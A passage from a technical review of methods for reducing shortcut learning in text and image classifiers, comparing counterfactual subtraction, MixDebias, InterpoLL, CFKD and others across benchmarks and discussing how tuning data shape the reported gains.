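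A debiasing method can raise in-distribution scores if the model relied too heavily on entity names, but part of this gain may have other sources. The ablation does not isolate the restriction by entity type, which could help even a model without name bias. When He and colleagues reran CoRE on LUKE, the in-distribution score fell slightly. CoRE will probably leave the standard score roughly unchanged.

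### Documents, claims and sentence pairs

CORSAIR, the method of Qian and colleagues, applies the same formula to ordinary text classification, where nobody has marked the biased part of the input. One counterfactual input hides every word, and CORSAIR represents it by the average of the training documents' representations. The other hides only the words that a keyword-extraction algorithm picks as content words, about 62% of the total.

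Across 11 datasets, CORSAIR raised average macro-F1 from 30.1 to 35.3 for the convolutional classifier and from 68.6 to 69.8 for RoBERTa. More than half of RoBERTa's total gain came from one dataset of economic news, where its F1 rose from 53.6 to 61.3. Its F1 fell on two small datasets. All of these test sets are in-distribution, so the results are evidence of better classification but not that CORSAIR removed any shortcut.

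In CORSAIR's ablation, a partial or untuned correction did worse than none. A classifier trained on rebalanced and augmented data scored 45.3 on average without CORSAIR and 46.7 with it. Subtracting only the keyword term gave 40.8, and fixing the weights at one half instead of searching for them gave 44.0.

Qian et al. and Wang et al. also report that subtraction makes predictions fairer, measured by how close they are to a uniform distribution over labels. Subtracting a correlated set of scores tends to flatten predictions anyway, so greater uniformity is little evidence that the resulting predictions are right.

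*Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced CLEVER, which trains two separate BERT models. One receives the claim and the evidence, and the other receives only the claim. CLEVER subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's. The training data omit the "not enough info" label, so scores are higher than in the FEVER results above.

| Test set | BERT | PoE | PoE, calibrated | CLEVER |
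|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER Symmetric | 72.1 | 76.4 | 78.6 | 84.7 |
| FEVER Hard | 78.1 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 90.2 |
| FEVER Adversarial | 61.9 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 68.3 |

The symmetric-set result is the most informative, because the hard set contains only claims that a claim-only model gets wrong. The shortcut therefore predicts the wrong label there, and the 90.2% may partly reflect over-correction. Xu and colleagues do not report in-distribution accuracy, which would show whether it does.

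CLEVER subtracts the claim-only model's output from the full model's. With two labels and a weight of 1, this picks whichever label the evidence made more probable. One claim names four states that allow the electric chair, and the evidence contradicts one of them. The full model gave "supports" 89% and the claim-only model gave it 98%, so CLEVER correctly answered "refutes". But it would also answer "refutes" for a true claim to which the full model gives 97% and the claim-only model 98%, even though two separately trained networks can easily differ by one point for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

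In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference*, Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2022) use a much simpler bias-only model, a logistic regression on hand-made features such as word overlap and negation. Their better variant subtracts c times the bias-only model's output from the main model's. They choose c on validation data, without labels, by minimising the KL divergence between the scaled bias-only predictions and the main model's. In the two-cue example this gives exactly c = 1, because an accurate model's average probability for the shortcut's label is 90%, the same as the shortcut-only model's.

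The next table shows BERT's results without and with subtraction, averaged over five runs. The first four rows show accuracy, and the last two show macro-F1.

| Test set | Ordinary training | PoE | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI mismatched | 84.8 → 84.8 | 84.2 → 83.9 | 85.1 → 84.9 |
| HANS | 65.6 → 68.1 | 69.9 → 72.2 | 66.3 → 71.0 |
| FEVER development | 86.3 → 86.5 | 85.5 → 85.0 | 86.4 → 80.7 |
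| FEVER Symmetric | 57.4 → 58.0 | 60.9 → 61.7 | 60.1 → 61.6 |
| Quora question pairs | 94.0 → 93.8 | 93.2 → 92.8 | 92.7 → 91.5 |
| PAWS | 31.3 → 35.1 | 44.0 → 50.7 | 32.7 → 58.5 |

For an ordinary model, subtraction barely reduced in-distribution performance, but its gains on challenge sets were modest and smaller than those from product of experts. An ideal product-of-experts model would need no further correction, so the gain from subtraction after product-of-experts training suggests that training had left some of the bias in place, as Clark and colleagues also found in their token experiments. The drop in the FEVER score after confidence regularisation shows that subtraction can do harm when another method has already lowered the model's confidence. Without the scaling by c, that score fell further, to 67.4%.

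The same correction worked on three published models without retraining. RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.1% on HANS and stayed at 88.6% on MNLI.

The results by sentence type support the argument that subtraction can only bring out evidence the model already has. When the hypothesis appears inside an "if" clause in the premise, accuracy was 25% for ordinary BERT, 66% for product of experts, and 80% for product of experts with subtraction. For pairs like "The artist believed the scientists slept" and "The artist believed the scientists", the accuracies were 0.3%, 0.8% and 1.2%. BERT had apparently not learned to interpret such sentences, and neither correction fixed this.

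### When the subtracted prediction is wrong

The correction depends on how accurately it estimates the shortcut's contribution. Running the model on masked text measures that model directly, but the inputs are unfamiliar to it, which is also why masking is a doubtful diagnostic. Niu and colleagues note that networks cannot process a missing input, and replace its scores with a learned constant that treats every answer as equally likely. If a model uses the shortcut only when it cannot find the content, subtracting its masked-text scores removes an influence that the original prediction never had.

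A separately trained bias-only model avoids strange inputs, but it measures how informative the shortcut is even if the main model doesn't use it. Suppose the main model in the two-cue example follows only the content cue, with log-odds of 1.39. Subtracting 2.20λ then changes its prediction whenever the cues agree, if λ is above 0.63. At λ = 1, this unbiased model would always predict against the shortcut and score 10% in distribution. The rule of Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues would choose c = 0.27 here, which does no harm. Using a separate bias-only model therefore requires first testing whether the main model depends on the shortcut.

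Both approaches also assume that the biased part can be separated from the content. Names in a sentence are easy to isolate, but word overlap is not, because hiding the premise also removes the overlap, so Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues compute it as a feature. CORSAIR's keyword algorithm ranks words by importance without information about bias, so it may hide a biased word as "content" and leave its effect uncorrected. Xu and colleagues found that some of CLEVER's errors came from claims with no obvious bias, where subtraction only removed useful information.

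The same word can be both a shortcut and real evidence for a label. In *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) study toxic comment detection, where insults and identity terms often signal toxicity but also occur in harmless messages. In one Twitter dataset, 76% of the comments containing "black" were labelled toxic. Their method has separate branches for the whole sentence, the suspect words, and the suspect words in context. It subtracts only the direct effect of the suspect words and keeps their effect in context.

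*Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) faces a similar difficulty with models that classify an image and a text together. It subtracts both the image-only and the text-only probabilities, with weights between 0 and 1 chosen by validation F1. Large weights would leave mainly the evidence that comes from combining the two, although the image or the text alone may be a good reason for a label.

Subtraction also assumes that the contributions of the shortcut and the content add together. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues point out that the split into direct and indirect effects is exact only for linear models.

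Counterfactual inference also requires more computation for each prediction. CoRE needs a second pass through the network for every input, although the empty-input scores are computed only once. CLEVER needs a second network of the same size, whereas a logistic regression adds almost no computation.

### Corrections for pretrained models

Corrections after training are more attractive for large pretrained models, because many users cannot retrain them. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) avoids masked inputs by changing the shortcut and keeping the content. A second language model rewrites the text once for each possible value of the shortcut, for instance changing the gender in a biography when the task is to predict occupation. The trained model classifies every version, and the method takes a weighted average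 of the outputs.

For two labels, Matton and colleagues prove that if the content and the shortcut are independent given the label, an accurate model's log-odds are

log-odds from the content + ln [P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)]

where s is the shortcut's value. This gives the condition under which subtracting a shortcut's log-odds is exact. In the two-cue example, the two versions of a text give the content's label 97.3% and 30.8%. Their plain average is 64.0%, so the content cue decides without any λ to tune. The correct probability is 80%, and weights of 0.74 and 0.26, which are how often the shortcut agrees and disagrees with that content in training, recover it exactly.

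The method estimates these weights from the probability the language model assigns to each version of the text. It uses equal weights if checks on unlabelled test data suggest the estimates are unreliable. Equal weights rank inputs in the right order, but the 50% threshold can be wrong when one shortcut value is much more one-sided than another. On two text benchmarks and six language models, the combined method beat other test-time corrections and often came close to fine-tuning on data without the shortcut. It needs a known shortcut with few possible values, so thousands of entity names would be hard to handle. Each prediction also requires one rewrite and one pass per value.

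Other methods change the network once instead of correcting each output. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does this for reward models, which score a language model's answers, often to provide a training signal. It finds neurons whose activity strongly correlates with one of five superficial features and fixes each neuron at its median value. This reduced the influence of those features without any training.

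In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) use singular value decomposition to split the change in a model's weights from fine-tuning into components ordered by size, then delete the smaller ones. For three language models on four datasets, keeping only the largest 5% to 20% of components reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than two points. (The abstract's "up to 5×" exceeds this range, since a 68% reduction is about threefold.) Deleting random components or the largest ones worked less well.

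The procedure needs no labels, but Sun and Troitskii chose how many components to keep by measuring the gap on data with known groups, so the reported reductions are the best available for each model and dataset. The method also fails to separate the shortcut from the task when fine-tuning taught only the shortcut. When Sun and Troitskii inserted a marker that perfectly predicted the sentiment of film reviews, deleting components undid the fine-tuning, and accuracy rose from about 51% towards the original model's 87%.

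Post-hoc corrections can also do worse than no correction. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, compared several on image features from CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a common space. One of them, PRISM, uses a language model to guess the likely biases from the class names, then removes the matching directions from the features. On UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object both correlate with the type of car, a linear classifier on uncorrected features scored 38.7% in the worst group where both cues mislead. PRISM scored 3.2%, or 17.7% when given the true shortcuts.

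Mertia and colleagues attribute the failure to overlap between the directions for the two shortcuts, which had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing one left part of the other, and the classifier then relied on what remained. PRISM did help on some datasets with a single shortcut.

Their own method does not require the shortcut to be identified. In the original features, 94.8% of unusually close pairs of images from different classes share at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method learns a linear map that pushes these close pairs apart and draws together distant images of the same class. A linear classifier on the mapped features reached 81.2% accuracy in the worst group, and overall accuracy rose from 81.2% to 90.6%. The pretrained network stays frozen, but training the map and the classifier still requires labelled images.

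## The methods compared on the same data

Most of the results so far come from studies that differ in model, test set and tuning, so the scores of two methods are rarely comparable. He et al. avoided much of this problem by applying focal loss, R-Drop, debiased focal loss (DFL), product of experts (PoE), CoRE and their own method, MixDebias, to the same two relation extractors, LUKE and IRE. They tested on TACRED, its relabelled versions TACREV and Re-TACRED, and the DREB version of each, which replaces the original names with ones that carry little bias. The table gives F1 on TACRED.

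| Method | LUKE, original | LUKE, DREB | IRE, original | IRE, DREB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.82 | 44.40 | 71.27 | 50.94 |
| Focal loss | 69.94 | 45.55 | 71.11 | 50.97 |
| R-Drop | 70.99 | 46.68 | 71.13 | 52.98 |
| DFL | 65.04 | 48.48 | 65.72 | 56.28 |
| PoE | 63.32 | 47.63 | 64.72 | 54.67 |
| CoRE | 70.04 | 47.87 | 70.43 | 55.00 |
| MixDebias | 69.93 | 62.44 | 71.99 | 70.02 |

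R-Drop and CoRE gained two to four points on DREB and changed the score on the original test by less than one point. DFL and PoE gained three to five points on DREB but lost between 5.6 and 7.5 on the original test. Focal loss had almost no effect. MixDebias gained 18 to 19 points on DREB and stayed within a point of ordinary training on the original test. With ordinary training, the IRE extractor scored 6.5 points higher on DREB than the LUKE extractor, which is more than any method except MixDebias added to LUKE.

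On TACREV, DFL and PoE lost 9 to 11 points on the original test and gained less than 3 on DREB. CoRE scored higher than either method on both tests. On Re-TACRED, ordinary LUKE fell furthest, from 88.92 on the original test to 39.40 on DREB. DFL and PoE gained more than CoRE on this dataset, and MixDebias raised the DREB score to 77.71.

He and colleagues give one score for each combination and do not report the variation between training runs. On another test with swapped names, Mensah and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points over three runs of ordinary LUKE, so a single gain of one or two points is weak evidence of an improvement. R-Drop and CoRE raised the DREB score in all six combinations of extractor and dataset, which is stronger evidence, but the six results are not independent because TACREV has the same training data as TACRED.

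The large drops in F1 with DFL and PoE may come partly from the label mix. Both methods also weaken the main model's preference for common labels, here "no_relation", so it may predict relations too often. DREB keeps the original label mix, so this would lower scores on both tests. Precision and recall would show whether the model overpredicts relations, but the comparison reports only F1.

### MixDebias and its two parts

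MixDebias adds a weighted cross-entropy to RDA, the consistency term that compares predictions before and after a change of names. The loss for an example with correct label y is

L = −[1 − (P(y) − λ P_c(y))] log P(y) + (β/2) [KL(P‖P′) + KL(P′‖P)]

P is the prediction for the original sentence, P′ the prediction for the sentence with new names, and P_c the prediction for the context without the names. He and colleagues call the weighted part CDA. At λ = 0 it is focal loss with γ = 1. Their best value was λ = 0.2, which adds at most 0.2 to the focal weight. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 90% with the names, focal loss gives the example a weight of 0.10. CDA gives it a weight of 0.26 if the model assigns the label 80% from the context alone, and 0.12 if it assigns only 10%. Examples that the model can solve from the context therefore count somewhat more.

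The ablation on TACRED shows that RDA accounts for nearly all of the gain:

| Version | LUKE, original | LUKE, DREB | IRE, original | IRE, DREB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MixDebias | 69.93 | 62.44 | 71.99 | 70.02 |
| Without CDA | 69.66 | 62.06 | 71.92 | 70.21 |
| Without RDA | 69.68 | 45.77 | 71.33 | 52.60 |

Without RDA, LUKE's DREB score is within a quarter of a point of its score with plain focal loss, as expected from the formula. Across all three datasets and both extractors, removing CDA changed the DREB score by less than one point in either direction, while removing RDA lowered it by 17 to 38 points. He et al. conclude that the two parts complement each other in most cases, but CDA's effect is so small that it could be noise. They also varied β between 0 and 1 and found that larger values always reduced the bias more, with a slight gain on the original TACRED and TACREV tests.

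### Training on the kind of edit that the test applies

RDA trains the model on sentences with swapped names, the same kind of edit that DREB applies, although the new names come from different sources. None of the competing methods used edited sentences in training. The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, ordinary training on name-swapped sentences with their original labels.

Two other studies include it. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, and Mensah and colleagues both trained extractors on TACRED and tested them on the original test set and on a version with swapped names. Each study also has its own method, which alters the vectors for names inside the network. Wang, Mo and colleagues replace a name's vector with a random point among the vectors of similar names, so the vector for "Bill Gates" might end up between those for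 Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos. Mensah and colleagues mix random noise into the vector and let the network learn how much. The table gives micro-F1 on the original test set, then on the version with swapped names.

| Study and extractor | Ordinary training | Training on swapped names | Blurred names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Mo and colleagues, RoBERTa | 71.1 / 62.3 | 66.6 / 65.8 | 70.8 / 68.0 |
| Mensah and colleagues, RoBERTa | 70.8 / 61.5 | 67.1 / 61.2 | 70.7 / 67.2 |
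| Mensah and colleagues, LUKE | 71.1 / 63.8 | 66.6 / 60.3 | 70.4 / 66.5 |

Training on swapped names lost about four points on the original test every time and gained on the swapped test in only one case out of three. Plain substitution also makes the training edit similar to the test edit, so that similarity cannot fully explain RDA's gain. RDA probably does better because it keeps the original sentence and its names in the cross-entropy and uses the edited sentence only for the penalty. But the two sets of tests are hard to compare. Ordinary extractors lost only 7 to 9 points on these swapped tests, against 26 for LUKE on DREB, so a gain of 18 points was not possible.

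He and colleagues offer some further evidence that MixDebias reduces dependence on names. When they gave the models only the names from the original test sentences, the ordinary model was usually almost certain of a relation, whereas the model trained with MixDebias spread its probability much more evenly across relations. They did not test MixDebias on unedited sentences whose names mislead, such as the one about Bibi and Islam, and DREB cannot detect any remaining reliance on entity types.

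### How one combined score hides a loss

He and colleagues summarise each method with a Bias Mitigation Efficiency (BME), the average of two ratios:

BME = ½ × (original F1 / baseline's original F1) + ½ × (DREB F1 / baseline's DREB F1)

For LUKE on TACRED, this gives

- DFL: ½ × (65.04 / 70.82 + 48.48 / 44.40) = ½ × (0.918 + 1.092) = 1.005
- R-Drop: ½ × (70.99 / 70.82 + 46.68 / 44.40) = ½ × (1.002 + 1.051) = 1.027

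DFL lowered the plain average of the two F1 scores from 57.6 to 56.8, although its BME is above 1, which suggests an improvement on ordinary training. R-Drop raised the average to 58.8. Focal loss has the same rounded BME as DFL, 1.01, but lost 0.9 points on the original test, compared with 5.8 for DFL.

This is because the baseline's DREB score is the smaller denominator, so one point on DREB counts as much as 1.6 points on the original TACRED test and 2.3 points on Re-TACRED. The distortion also changes the order of methods. For LUKE on Re-TACRED, DFL has a BME of 1.03 and R-Drop 1.02, although DFL lost 4.8 points on the original test and R-Drop gained 0.6. The worse a model does on the challenge set before debiasing, the larger the in-distribution loss that can go unnoticed in the BME. Reporting the two changes in points avoids this. Anyone who needs a single number can weight the two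 scores by how often each kind of input is likely to occur.

### Why CoRE gains 17 points on one test and 3 on another

Wang and colleagues reported that CoRE raised LUKE's macro-F1 from 51.9 to 69.3 on their filtered version of TACRED, which keeps only the sentences whose names suggest the wrong relation. On DREB, the gain was 3.5 points.

A third test helps explain the difference. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, built ENTRED from TACRED by replacing the names of people and organisations with random ones from Wikipedia. To find names that mislead the extractor, the procedure draws new ones, up to 200 times, if the extractor still gets a sentence right.

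| Test set | LUKE | LUKE with CoRE | IRE | IRE with CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered: names suggest the wrong relation (macro-F1) | 51.9 | 69.3 | 56.4 | 73.6 |
| ENTRED: names redrawn until the extractor fails | 45.0 | 61.7 | 49.3 | 64.2 |
| DREB: names chosen to carry little bias | 44.4 | 47.9 | 50.9 | 55.0 |

CoRE gains 15 to 17 points on test examples selected for misleading names and about 4 on those selected for neutral ones. In the two-cue example, subtracting the shortcut's log-odds from those of an accurate model with λ = 1 raises accuracy from 0% to 80% on data where the shortcut is always wrong. On data where the shortcut's value carries no evidence, its log-odds are zero, so accuracy is 80% with or without the correction.

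This also suggests that LUKE's low scores on DREB and on the filtered set have different causes. If the new names in DREB carry little bias, LUKE fails there mostly because it can no longer rely on familiar names and makes too little use of the sentence. Training with RDA can teach the network to use evidence it would otherwise ignore, which subtraction cannot do. The filtered set's smaller share of "no_relation" pairs may also have contributed to CoRE's gain there.

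Wang, Mo and colleagues tested CoRE on RoBERTa with their copy of ENTRED, and F1 fell from 62.3 to 61.2. Ordinary RoBERTa lost only nine points on that test, so the names in it were probably less misleading for this extractor. Focal loss had a similar effect on every test set, adding 0.5 points for LUKE on the filtered set, 2.1 on ENTRED and 1.2 on DREB.

### A comparison on language understanding

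Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared nine existing methods with a new one, InterpoLL, on BERT. They trained on MNLI, FEVER and Quora question pairs, with five random seeds each, and tested on the ordinary development sets, on HANS, FEVER Symmetric and PAWS, and on stress tests for a wider range of weaknesses.

InterpoLL trains a small model, TinyBERT, and treats the examples that it gets wrong as bias-conflicting. When BERT trains on any other example, InterpoLL mixes the example's internal representation with that of a random bias-conflicting example of the same class:

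z = (1 − λ) z_i + λ z_j

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, drawn again each time. For instance, a contradiction that contains "not" is mixed with a share of one that does not. The label stays correct, but the signal from the shortcut weakens. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tasks for ordinary training, InterpoLL and five of the other methods. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains its final layer on balanced groups.

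| Method | Ordinary test | Challenge sets | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8 | 50.7 | 63.1 |
| PoE | 86.5 | 61.0 | 63.1 |
| Confidence regularisation | 87.2 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.8 | 62.2 | 64.2 |
| DFR | 87.0 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| InterpoLL | 87.4 | 67.1 | 68.9 |

All nine existing methods scored within about two points of each other on the challenge sets. They gained at least ten points there but at most 1.6 on the stress tests, so most of the improvement was specific to the biases the challenge sets target. InterpoLL gained 5.8 points on the stress tests.

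PoE lost only 1.3 points in distribution here, compared with 7.5 for LUKE on TACRED. This fits the explanation above, because the classes in MNLI are balanced and PoE had no useful label preference to remove. On FDCL18, a set of tweets labelled for abusive language, PoE lost much more, 11.8 points of average accuracy, but raised accuracy on the minority groups from 35.6% to 53.1%.

InterpoLL also improved eight larger models, with average gains of 5.4 to 6.7 points on five test sets. T5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, scored 78.9% on HANS after ordinary training, more than the 75.6% of BERT with InterpoLL. But on PAWS it scored only 51.2%, against 56.9% for BERT with InterpoLL, so using a larger model does not remove the need for debiasing. Training on MNLI took five hours with InterpoLL, compared with four for ordinary training, six for PoE, seven for confidence regularisation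 and eight for Just Train Twice.

Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a small classifier can recover the word-overlap cue from each model's representations, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. The score was 2.9 after ordinary training, 3.9 after PoE, 4.5 after confidence regularisation and 2.7 after InterpoLL. PoE and confidence regularisation improved HANS accuracy but made the cue easier to recover than ordinary training did. The results for PoE and Just Train Twice are identical, including the standard deviations, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

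Another of their results is hard to believe. When they mislabelled 5% of the training examples, ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, InterpoLL's fell to 64.8%, and the four other debiasing methods they tested did worse than ordinary training. This ranking fits the argument that weighting examples by difficulty emphasises mislabelled ones. But random errors in 5% of the labels normally reduce BERT's accuracy far less, so the experiment needs repeating.

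### A comparison on images

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods on data with very few bias-conflicting images. They built two versions of each of four datasets, and each version has 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut is balanced in one class and 98% one-sided in the other. Every bias-conflicting group therefore has only eight training and two validation images. They used a fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, without changing it.

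The comparison started with one ResNet-18 per dataset, trained from scratch in the ordinary way, and applied each method to correct that network. The methods included DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The last two use a direction in the network's internal representation that stands for the shortcut. P-ClArC projects that direction out, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on sensitivity to it.

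The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new images in four steps:

1. A generative model edits each image until the biased network changes its prediction.
2. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the edit changed only the shortcut, and the new image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The network's last layer trains again on the enlarged set.

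The table gives the average of the four group accuracies for five of the nine settings, and the mean over all nine. The shortcut is background brightness in Squares, gender in the hair-colour task (CelebA Blond), the colour cast of a hospital's images in the tumour task (Camelyon17) and size in Follicles.

| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
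| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean of nine settings | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD was best in six of the nine settings, but it had information that the others lacked. Its teacher was not a human expert but a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on a balanced version of the dataset, where the shortcut does not help predict the label. The other methods received only the group labels of the biased images. Bender is also one of the inventors of CFKD. The most surprising result is CFKD's failure on asymmetric Camelyon17. The researchers could not explain it, because judging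 whether the generated images were realistic requires medical training.

DFR did poorly on the artificial datasets because it had only 32 balanced images in each for retraining the last layer, and the network had already memorised most of these sets, leaving almost no loss to learn from. On Follicles it had 372 images, of which the network classified 81.6% correctly, and DFR gained ten points. In the experiments of Korakakis and colleagues, which had far more bias-conflicting examples, DFR was one of the best existing methods.

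With two validation images per minority group, getting one more image right raises the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, so choosing settings on such data is close to guessing. For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the projection after the network's first layer, but test accuracy was highest with it after the sixth. The problem was worst for methods with many settings. Delzer and Bender also repeated the tests with group labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by the regions that influenced the network. SpRAy gave usable labels in only five of the nine test setups. With its labels, RR-ClArC's score on Follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network. The reported scores are averages over groups, so they do not show how much accuracy each correction would lose on data with the original bias.

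### Patterns across the comparisons

In each comparison, the best-performing method was one that the researchers who ran it had helped to devise, so the size of the differences should be treated with some caution. All three of these methods, MixDebias, InterpoLL and CFKD, show the network a class with its usual shortcut altered or weakened, while most of their competitors reweight or correct what the biased data already contain. This advantage should be greatest when bias-conflicting examples are rare, since reweighting eight images cannot provide as much variety as adding hundreds of new ones. For MixDebias and CFKD, the new examples also resemble the test data, which is another reason for caution. InterpoLL is less open to this objection because it only mixes existing examples and its test sets contain no such mixtures.

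The benefit of debiasing also grew with the strength of the shortcut. Korakakis and colleagues added a prefix to MNLI hypotheses that gave the true label with probability p and a random label otherwise, then tested with random prefixes:

| p | Ordinary training | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80.1 | 80.3 |
| 0.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| 0.6 | 60.9 | 73.5 |
| 0.8 | 55.9 | 72.9 |

InterpoLL made no difference up to p = 0.4 and gained 17 points at p = 0.8. In relation extraction, MixDebias also helped more where the gap between LUKE's original and DREB scores was larger. The gap was 26 points on TACRED, 30 on TACREV and 50 on Re-TACRED, and MixDebias closed 68%, 76% and 77% of it. CoRE closed between 5% and 14%, and its gain was smallest on Re-TACRED, where the gap was largest.

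## Tuning the strength and checking what was removed

Every method has a parameter that controls its strength, such as γ in debiased focal loss, α in R-Drop, β in RDA or λ in counterfactual inference. Raising it usually lowers the in-distribution score and, up to a point, raises the challenge-set score. Practitioners choose its value by comparing models on validation data, so the make-up of those data largely determines how much bias remains.

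### How the tuning data decide the outcome

In the two-cue example, debiased focal loss produces a model that follows the shortcut when γ is below 0.37, the content cue when γ is between 0.37 and 1.63, and the opposite of the shortcut when γ is higher. If a share c of the validation examples conflicts with the bias, these three models score 1 − c, 80% and c on the validation set. The content-following model scores highest only if c is between 20% and 80%. Validation data with the same bias as the training data have c = 10%, so tuning γ on them gives a value too low to change anything. A reversed challenge set has c = 100%, so tuning on it gives a value that over-corrects.

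Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested how much this matters for real networks. They vary the tuning data through the formula

Acc(a) = Σ_g p_g^a · Acc_g / Σ_g p_g^a

where p_g is the share of group g in the data and Acc_g is the accuracy on that group. At a = 1 the score reflects the original bias, at a = 0 every group counts equally, and at a = −1 the rare groups dominate. In the two-cue example, the content-following model has the highest score only when a is between −0.63 and 0.63.

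They trained nine models per method, combining three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay, and selected the best one for each of seven values of a from −1 to 2. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men (0.86% of the training images) depended most on a for the methods that could improve it most: weighting by inverse group size, Group DRO, and RUBi, which uses a bias-only branch much as product of experts does. Accuracy barely varied with a for two other methods, but neither improved on ordinary training.

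Shrestha and colleagues also could not reproduce the published CelebA results of Learning from Failure. With the default constant q = 0.7, the method scored 86% on blond men but did poorly on the other groups. With q = 0.1, the best value they found, it averaged 77.8% over the four groups, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training. They ran each method only once on this dataset.

Their group accuracies also show that an average can obscure the source of a method's improvement. Weighting by inverse group size raised the average from 80.3% to 87.4%. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 77.8% for blond men, but also from 83.3% to 95.0% for blond women, whose images agree with the bias. It fell by 8 to 10 points for people who are not blond. Part of the gain therefore came from predicting "blond" more often.

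Liu and colleagues found that methods that need no group labels in training depend on tuning data in a similar way. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA. CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the hardest fraction of examples.

| Method | Tuned on average accuracy | Tuned on worst-group accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 36.1 | 64.4 | 1.8 |
| Learning from Failure | 24.4 | 77.2 | 3.2 |
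| Just Train Twice | 40.6 | 81.1 | 2.0 |

All three scores in the first column are below the 47.2% that ordinary training reached when tuned on worst-group accuracy. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) calls this kind of loss the Price of Unawareness. The measure is above 1 when a method's worst-group accuracy is lower if the model is chosen without group labels than if it is chosen with them.

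The labelled validation set can be small. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds when tuned on 119 labelled images, about the same as with the full validation set, which is ten times as large. With half as many images, accuracy fell to 76.0%.

Delzer and Bender reach a similar conclusion in a later study. They argue that earlier evaluations often used validation sets with many minority examples, which makes tuning easier than it would be in practice. In their own experiments, the validation data had the same bias as the training data and too few minority examples for reliable tuning.

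### Tuning without group labels

When nobody has labelled the shortcut, a biased classifier's predictions can replace the missing labels. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) splits the validation set by the true label and the biased classifier's prediction, then averages the accuracy of the model being tuned over these groups. If the biased classifier in the two-cue example follows the shortcut, this score is 50% for a shortcut-following model and 80% for a content-following one, just as on a balanced challenge set. Using the lowest group accuracy instead of the average works better when there are few classes. The score is less reliable if the biased classifier has also learned the content, because some bias-conflicting examples are then grouped with the aligned ones.

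The method in Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses no group labels at any stage. It trains a network until it fits the training data, applies a fixed perturbation to each input, and records which predictions flip. Networks classify bias-aligned examples by a shared rule but fit bias-conflicting examples through details of the individual inputs, so their predictions for the bias-conflicting examples flip far more often. Kumar used the examples identified this way to rebalance the Waterbirds training data. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when rebalancing with the true group labels. Just Train Twice reached only 62.5% on this dataset when tuned without group labels. The trainer still has to choose the perturbation.

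### Why the test set must not choose the setting

Tuning on the challenge set later used to measure success inflates the result, even if no setting over-corrects. HANS scores for BERT with product of experts had a standard deviation of about four points between training runs. If someone runs nine equally good settings once each, the best score will on average be 1.5 standard deviations, or about six points, above the true value. Averaging five runs per setting still leaves an error of almost three points. Several of the published gains on HANS are no larger than this.

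Grunenwald and colleagues chose the strength λ of their invariance penalty by accuracy on data where the shortcut is reversed. This leaks information about the test data, but it probably matters little for their largest gains, which are far bigger than the differences between most values of λ. Their results across values of λ do show why a value that works on one dataset may fail on another. In one experiment, they inserted misleading words into news articles and flipped a share of the training labels. The next table gives the accuracy on reversed data.

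| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | λ = 50 | λ = 75 | λ = 100 | λ = 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
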